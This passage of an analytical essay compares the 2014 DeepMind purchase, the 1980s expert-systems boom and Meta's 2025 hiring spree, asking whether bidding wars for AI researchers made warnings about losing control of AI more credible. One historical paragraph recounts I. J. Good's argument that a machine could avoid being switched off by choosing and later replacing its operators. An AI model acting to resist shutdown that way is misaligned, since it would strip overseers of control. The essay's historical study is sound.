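| Oct–Dec 2013 | Facebook appoints LeCun (9 December) | DeepMind's Atari paper (December) | Barrat, *Our Final Invention* (1 October) | – | – |
| Jan–Mar 2014 | Google buys DeepMind (26 January) | – | Tegmark, *Our Mathematical Universe* (January) | – | Russell talks to GiveWell (28 February) |
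| Apr–Jun 2014 | Baidu appoints Ng (16 May) | – | – | *Transcendence* (April) | Article by Hawking and colleagues (19 April); Musk on killer machines (June) |
| Jul–Sep 2014 | – | ImageNet error down to 6.7% | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (July) | – | Musk compares AI to nuclear weapons (August) |
| Oct–Dec 2014 | – | – | Lanier, *The Myth of AI* (November) | – | Musk calls AI the "biggest existential threat" (October); Hawking on the BBC (2 December) |
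| Jan–Mar 2015 | – | – | Tim Urban's essays on superhuman AI (22–27 January) | *Ex Machina* (January) | Puerto Rico conference (2–5 January); open letter (January); Gates (28 January); Altman (25 February) |
| Apr–Sep 2015 | – | – | Open Philanthropy's review (August) | – | Grants from Musk's gift (1 July); DeepMind's ethics board meets (14 August) |
| Oct–Dec 2015 | OpenAI announced (11 December) | ImageNet winner beats a trained person | – | – | – |

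### What the order rules out

*Ex Machina* came out too late to have prompted the 2014 warnings. Bostrom's book was published too late to have prompted the April article, though the article's four authors may already have known his arguments. *Diary of a Doomer* describes that article as the first loud public effort to raise awareness of the danger.

Google's purchase of DeepMind didn't prompt the books and films of 2014 either. Tegmark's book came out in the same month as the purchase and *Transcendence* less than three months later, too soon for them to have been made in response. Bostrom's book came out six months after the purchase and must also have been well under way when it happened. Several of the things that drew attention to AI risk in 2014 would therefore have appeared without the purchase, although they might have had a smaller audience.

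A publicity campaign by the existing AI-risk groups is also an unlikely explanation. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that in April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research.

The order of events fits several other explanations. Technical progress came before everything else, so timing cannot rule it out as a cause. Private contact with worried researchers also came early, as in Price's taxi ride in 2011 and Musk's talk with Hassabis in 2012. The DeepMind purchase came before all the famous public warnings, which is consistent with it having made people readier to listen.

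Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, about the dangers of AI at least as capable as people, came out less than four months before the DeepMind purchase, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out about six months after it. Journalists and donors credit Bostrom's book with the rise in concern far more often than Barrat's, as one would expect if the purchase had made readers more receptive to such warnings. But the two books are different, Bostrom was an Oxford professor whom Musk recommended, and the Atari paper and the April article also came out between them, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

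In February 2015, Altman publicly called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later, he wrote to Musk about getting ahead of Google. In public at least, he described AI itself as the danger before he proposed a rival to Google, as one would expect if the race mainly changed how people who were already worried acted. But Google had owned DeepMind for more than a year by then, so the purchase could have influenced both statements.

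### A test with daily counts

The twelve weeks between 26 January and 19 April 2014 are the best period in which to look for an effect of the DeepMind purchase. Outsiders knew the reported price, but neither the article by Hawking and his colleagues nor Bostrom's book had come out. Russell spoke to GiveWell in February, but that was not a news event.

A researcher could count each day's stories about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. She should separate those that mention Google or DeepMind, since any large purchase gets a few days of coverage. Each candidate cause should produce a different pattern in the remaining stories.

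| Main cause of attention | Expected pattern in stories that don't mention Google or DeepMind |
|---|---|
| The DeepMind purchase | A rise soon after 26 January that lasts until 19 April |
| Technical progress | A gradual rise, or jumps after published results |
| Bostrom's book | No lasting rise before July 2014 |
| Warnings by famous people | Jumps in April, August, October and December 2014 |
| Films | Short jumps around release dates, mostly in reviews |

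A single newspaper would print too few stories to show a rise in coverage. At the average rate Fast and Horvitz found, the New York Times would have mentioned loss of control about twice in those twelve weeks. If a larger group of newspapers normally printed two such stories a day, they would print about 166 in the same period. Chance would rarely change that total by more than about 37 from one twelve-week period to the next, so a rise of a quarter would stand out. In practice, the rise would have to be larger, because newspapers reprint agency reports and stories come in clumps.

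Some of the data already exist. The GDELT Project's *A Television News Chronology Of The Most Important Topics & Things 2009-2019* describes a daily catalogue of the people, companies and subjects mentioned on the main American news channels. Stanford HAI announced a tool that searches transcripts of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC back to January 2010. But television is a poor place to look for the effect of a London start-up's sale, so finding nothing there would prove little. Newspaper archives and the Reddit posts, which carry exact dates, would be better.

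Flat counts until 19 April would be strong evidence against the idea that the price alone alarmed the press. They would be much weaker evidence against the idea that the race made people readier to believe an argument, because that readiness might not show until somebody gave them the argument. Daily counts also measure how much attention a subject gets, so a mocking story about a "Terminator centre" adds as much to them as a serious one.

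A researcher could measure the credibility of warnings before and after January 2014 by removing the dates and names from articles about them and asking readers how seriously each journalist took the danger. The 2012 stories about the Cambridge centre and the 2014 stories about Hawking's article would make a good comparison because both involved eminent scientists. But Hawking was much more famous than anyone behind the centre, so the researcher would also need articles from both periods about warnings by less famous people.

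## Two other hiring booms: the 1980s and 2025

Companies had competed for AI researchers once before, in the early 1980s, but hardly anyone in public life responded by worrying that machines might escape human control. If seeing companies bid for researchers was enough to make that danger credible in 2014, it should have had a similar effect thirty years earlier. Companies began another round of bidding in 2025, offering far more money, and this time some said they wanted to build superintelligence.

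### The boom in expert systems

Companies in the 1980s wanted expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement in one narrow field. An engineer interviewed the specialist and wrote down the answers as if-then rules. The program compared the facts of a case with its rules, added any conclusion to the facts, and repeated this until it had an answer. Johnson (1984), in *Thinking About Thinking*, gives a rule from Mycin, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. If the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then the bacteria may well be a type called bacteroides. Mycin applied such rules without a model of the human body.

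By 1986, an expert system that helped a computer maker configure its orders was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, almost as much as Google later paid for Hinton's company. The estimate comes from Russell's textbook, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a review of the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. According to the same passage, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

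Researchers were scarce then too. In August 1984 Johnson went to the main American AI conference, held in Austin, where one researcher described the recruiters as "the people in suits and ties chasing the people with the bushy hair". Attendance had grown from about 800 in 1980 to more than 3,000, and two-thirds of the attendees came from outside academia. Only 25 to 30 students a year earned doctorates in AI, and a Xerox scientist told Johnson that Bell Labs would have hired them all if it could.

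Many professors went into business. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was getting several calls a week from companies that wanted to send him staff, commission projects or get his software. He decided that this "sounds like a company", and in 1981 he and some colleagues founded two. A former analyst recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that one of them, Teknowledge, was the most hyped firm in the business, and that he earned his biggest investment-banking bonus by helping it raise money. Roger Schank of Yale, who also had a company, complained on a conference panel that science had become the least appealing job on the market (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). He also reported that a government research agency had more money than it could find scientists to spend it on.

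Business Week ran a cover story headlined "AI: It's Here" just before the conference. The 1980s make a fairly good test because they had scarce experts, eager companies and excited journalists. But much of the money went into start-ups and government programmes, so newspapers had nothing to report like a $400 million price for a few dozen people.

### Japan's project and the Western response

In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. Kazuhiro Fuchi led its forty researchers and broke with Japanese custom by hiring young people. According to a New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project eventually cost $400 million and "spread fear in the United States" that Japan would overtake the American computer industry.

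Other governments and companies soon responded. American firms set up a joint research company in Austin. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a $600 million programme that included self-driving tanks, and eventually spent about $1 billion. Britain started the Alvey programme and the European Commission started ESPRIT. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* explains that European officials returned from a conference in Japan believing that the country had found a better way to organise industrial research and might lead the world in computers.

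In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued for an American effort. *The great race*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes them as saying they wrote the book "because we are worried". They expected the new machines to change work as much as the Industrial Revolution had, which is close to what people now mean by transformative AI. But they worried that America would lose its two- or three-year lead, and they wanted a national laboratory to protect it. Feigenbaum also had two AI companies that stood to gain if readers believed him.

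### What people feared in the 1980s

Apart from fears about Japan, the most common were about jobs, weapons and surveillance. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, asked whether thinking machines would put people out of work. The foreword to Kernoff's trade directory, *1986 Whos Who in AI*, lists this among four questions that people often raised.

Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine described the public's fears on the panel with Schank. He had just come from a seminar run by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, where people from many walks of life had discussed the effects of AI. Some were afraid that computers would destroy their privacy, and others feared becoming cogs in a faceless machine. A third fear, which he called the "Frankenstein Anxiety", was of losing one's job and becoming superfluous, rather than of a creature turning on its maker. The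 researchers on the panel were more worried about an "AI winter", in which disappointed companies and generals would stop paying for their work.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, did treat the recruiting as a sign of danger. Reviewing Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983, he warned students that the companies most eager to hire them were also the most involved in finding better ways to kill people. He also feared that people would give up the right to decide their own values in exchange for convenience. Both fears concerned what people would do with computers, or let computers do for them. He thought it was absurd to imagine a machine that could handle every problem a human mind can.

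Critics of military computing came closest to the later idea of losing control. Borning (1987) described a false alarm on 3 June 1980, when a display at an American bomber command showed submarine-launched missiles on their way. Peace Magazine's *Star Wars* argued that President Reagan's planned missile defence would have to react so fast that computers would be central to it, making accidental war more likely. Jacky (2023), in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, lists articles he wrote on such dangers from 1985 to 1987. These critics feared a catastrophe as large as any Hawking described, but they expected it to come from unreliable computers rather than overly capable ones.

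A few people did write about highly capable machines escaping control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of new ideas about catastrophic AI, has two entries for the 1980s. In 1982 Good suggested building an ultra-intelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems of ethics. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threatened human existence but that a culture had to build them anyway to survive other dangers. The timeline lists only new ideas, so it can't show how often people repeated old ones, and the New York Times occasionally mentioned loss of control in these years. But loss of control wasn't on Waldrop's list, and it didn't come up in the quarrel over Feigenbaum's book.

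### Why the first boom caused so little alarm

One explanation is that nobody had yet worked out the case for worry. Burden et al. describe most thinking about the control of AI before 2000 as extremely speculative. This is broadly right, though Good had got surprisingly far by 1970. He argued that people could not rely on switching off a dangerous machine, because it could recommend who should operate it, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to attend to its motives. He called for an association to study the problem and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980.

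Even Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the stars of the boom, discussed the danger in a 1983 afterword to a science-fiction story, according to a post by Muehlhauser copied on the Longterm Wiki. The next year Minsky told an audience of corporate visitors in Austin that machines could be conscious, according to Johnson, whose account does not mention any threat. The argument existed in the 1980s, but it lacked the popular book, research institute and rich supporters that it had by 2014.

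A second explanation is that the companies weren't trying to build general intelligence. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, told Johnson that its goal was programs that could do anything intellectual that people can. But the companies sold aids for diagnosing illness or finding oil, even if one brochure read "We've built a better brain". Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about such narrow products. He knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and they had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 article in Fortune opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but went on to explain how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

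The technology was also less unsettling. An expert system contained only rules that people had written, and anyone could read them. Another Fortune article noted in 1984 that such systems couldn't learn. DeepMind's Atari program learned ways of playing that no programmer had written down, so it was easier to imagine a later version doing something its makers hadn't intended.

The 1980s boom also ended in a bust. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and in 1992 Japan offered the Fifth Generation software for free. The bust may have stopped a slow-growing fear of AI from spreading, but it came too late to explain why there was so little fear during the boom. Companies had chased AI researchers for at least five years before the 1987 collapse, whereas Hawking and his colleagues published their warning only sixteen months after the auction at Lake Tahoe.

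Experts' caution doesn't explain the difference either. Schank told the 1984 panel that the field was nowhere near a solution, but LeCun and Ng also told the public that human-level AI was far away, and Musk and Hawking still gave their warnings.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In June 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepared training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg was personally recruiting for a new superintelligence group, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses*. Within weeks he had put Wang in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs. The lab's purpose was to develop AGI, according to Outlook India's *Meta Escalates AGI Race With Launch Of Superintelligence Labs*.

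Altman made the offers famous by saying on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered many of his staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay (Fortune, 2025). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was being dishonest and added, "The market's hot. It's not that hot" (Entrepreneur, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). A researcher who had moved to Meta also denied getting such a bonus, according to Bort and Temkin's *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (2025).

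Both executives had reasons to distort the truth. Altman could make his rival look desperate, and Bosworth had to face thousands of employees who had not been offered $100 million. Later reports suggest Altman was wrong about the bonuses but roughly right about the scale. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, quotes WIRED's finding that Meta had made OpenAI staff at least ten offers of up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a newsletter article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Bloomberg's figure for a researcher from Apple. The Information spoke to someone at OpenAI who had turned Zuckerberg down.

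| Reported sum | What it was | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Signing bonus for OpenAI staff | Altman; Meta denied it |
| Up to $300 million over four years | Total pay, at least ten offers | WIRED, quoted by Siegler |
| $200 million over several years | Total pay for Ruoming Pang of Apple | Bloomberg, via *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* |
| $25 million | Typical offer to early OpenAI staff | Unnamed researcher, The Information |
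| About $400,000 a year | Median pay of a research scientist at Meta | Fortune |

The top offer comes to $75 million a year. Fortune noted that shares and bonuses can triple base pay at Meta, but the offer would still be about sixty times what an ordinary research scientist there earned. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, another DeepLearning.AI article, some of the pay in Meta's packages compensated recruits for shares they gave up when they left their old employers.

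The competition continued in 2026 and changed direction. Xinzhiyuan's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reported that John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis, left Google for Anthropic in June. In late July Lilian Weng left a start-up she had co-founded, saying she was exhausted. Two days later, news came out that she would lead OpenAI's research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. OpenAI was now hiring for work on the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, which had been an obscure idea during the expert-systems boom.

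Companies also bought other firms in 2026, though not always mainly to hire their staff. SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of programming tools valued at $60 billion, whose products were already popular. Cursor's head of recruiting said only 50 people in the world could do some of the jobs he had to fill, according to a Business Insider story reported by IT Home (2026). In 2014, Bengio had given the same number for deep-learning experts. In China, top specialists were earning up to 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

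### How people interpreted the pay

Most commentators attributed the pay to competition between companies and did not treat it as a sign that superintelligence was near. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compared the researchers to star athletes, citing a technology podcast that marked each move with a baseball-card-style picture and the word "TRADED". It also noted that the median chief executive of a large American company earned $17.1 million in 2024. Siegler thought Zuckerberg felt an existential need to get back into the race.

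Ning Mingliang (2026), a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gave a fuller economic explanation. He described the high pay as a kind of insurance, because a company considers how much it would lose if a rival hired the researcher. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026. Ten people at $75 million a year would cost about a tenth of one per cent of that amount. Ning expected the high pay to last only as long as the companies had cash to spend, and pointed out that Amazon's investment was about to exceed the cash its business brought in.

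Companies in China were paying for practical knowledge, which is valuable whether or not an employer believes in superintelligence. Zhineng Yongxian's *从实习生日薪5000* (2026) explained that researchers carry "recipes" in their heads, such as how to mix training data and which experiments have already failed. One full-scale experiment could cost 100 million yuan, far more than the salary of someone who knew how to avoid a mistake. One recruiter thought only about 200 people in the country could lead a large training run.

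Some people did read more into the moves. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Meta's offers cheap compared with the value that AI companies were creating. When Jumper joined Anthropic, a popular online commentator said the company must have some astonishing secret for so many people to join it. MIT Technology Review had made the same argument in 2014 about buyers. The argument is slightly stronger when applied to employees, because researchers who have seen one laboratory's unpublished work and choose another may know something. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning his staff at the time that more and more recruits were coming for the money. If he was right, Anthropic's pay could explain their arrival without any secret.

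The person who turned Zuckerberg down may not have sent a costly signal either. OpenAI's valuation had risen from under $20 billion to $260 billion in four years, so a researcher with shares might have given up little by staying.

### Why 2025 is a weak test

Even if elites had become much more worried in 2025, it would be hard to attribute that to the hiring. A donor in 2014 might have relied on DeepMind's sale price to judge the technology, but in 2025 the same donor could open a chatbot and judge its work directly. The programs also kept improving during the hiring spree, so opinion polls from those years would reflect both the hiring and the improvements.

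Many elites had also already made up their minds about AI risk. In May 2023, two years before Meta's offers, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Altman and Gates signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio had played down the danger a decade earlier, when companies were bidding for deep-learning researchers. They changed their minds after AI systems themselves became impressive. Business coverage of AI risk had been rising steeply since ChatGPT's release.

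In October 2025, soon after the hiring spree, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement cites the companies' declared goal of building superintelligence but does not mention pay. The hiring may have helped to publicise that goal, since Meta had put it in the name of its new laboratory, but OpenAI had been open about wanting to build AGI for years.

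### What the comparison suggests

| | 1980–87 | 2012–14 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Expert systems, faster computers | Better products; AGI at DeepMind | AGI or superintelligence at several companies |
| Case for fearing loss of control | A few essays and novels | Research institutes, then Bostrom's book | Familiar to most elites |
| What outsiders could see | Demonstrations at trade fairs | Image labelling, Atari games | Products in daily use |
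| Most prominent fears | Japan, jobs, weapons | Loss of control, Google's power | Loss of control, jobs and others, mostly voiced before the hiring |

The 1980s boom is strong evidence against the boldest version of the claim. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that version is as likely as a more modest one, in which a race only makes people readier to accept an existing argument. Under the boldest version, she expects a visible scramble to alarm elites 90% of the time. Under the modest one, she expects this only 5% of the time when no well-known argument is around. The 1980s boom came without alarm, which had a 10% chance under the boldest version and a 95% chance under the modest one, so her confidence in the boldest version falls from 50% to just under 10%. If she had expected alarm only half the time under the boldest version, her confidence would fall to about a third. The 2025 boom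 hardly changes these numbers, because she would have expected worried elites that year under either version.

In all three periods, people with money or power paid for a competitor when a rival seemed to be ahead. American companies and the Pentagon did this when Japan announced its project, Musk and Altman did it when Google owned DeepMind, and Zuckerberg did it when Meta fell behind OpenAI. People seem to need a theory about dangerous machines before they fear the machines, but apparently not before they fear a rival.

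A hiring boom may make warnings more credible only when the warnings are already circulating and at least one of the companies says it is building the technology they describe. But two comparisons can't separate the effects of these conditions from each other, or from the effect of the change in technology. The 1980s lacked a well-known argument that AI was dangerous, a company that aimed at AGI, and programs that learned for themselves, and any one of these might have made the difference. The Cold War may also have mattered, since people who expected a nuclear war had less attention to spare for hypothetical machines.

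The hiring of self-driving car engineers from about 2015, when Uber took 40 people from Carnegie Mellon, would be another useful case. By then the argument about AI risk was well known and the programs could learn, but the companies were trying to build self-driving cars, not AGI. If founders and donors who watched that contest became more worried about losing control of AI, then hiring can cause alarm even when a company isn't aiming at AGI.
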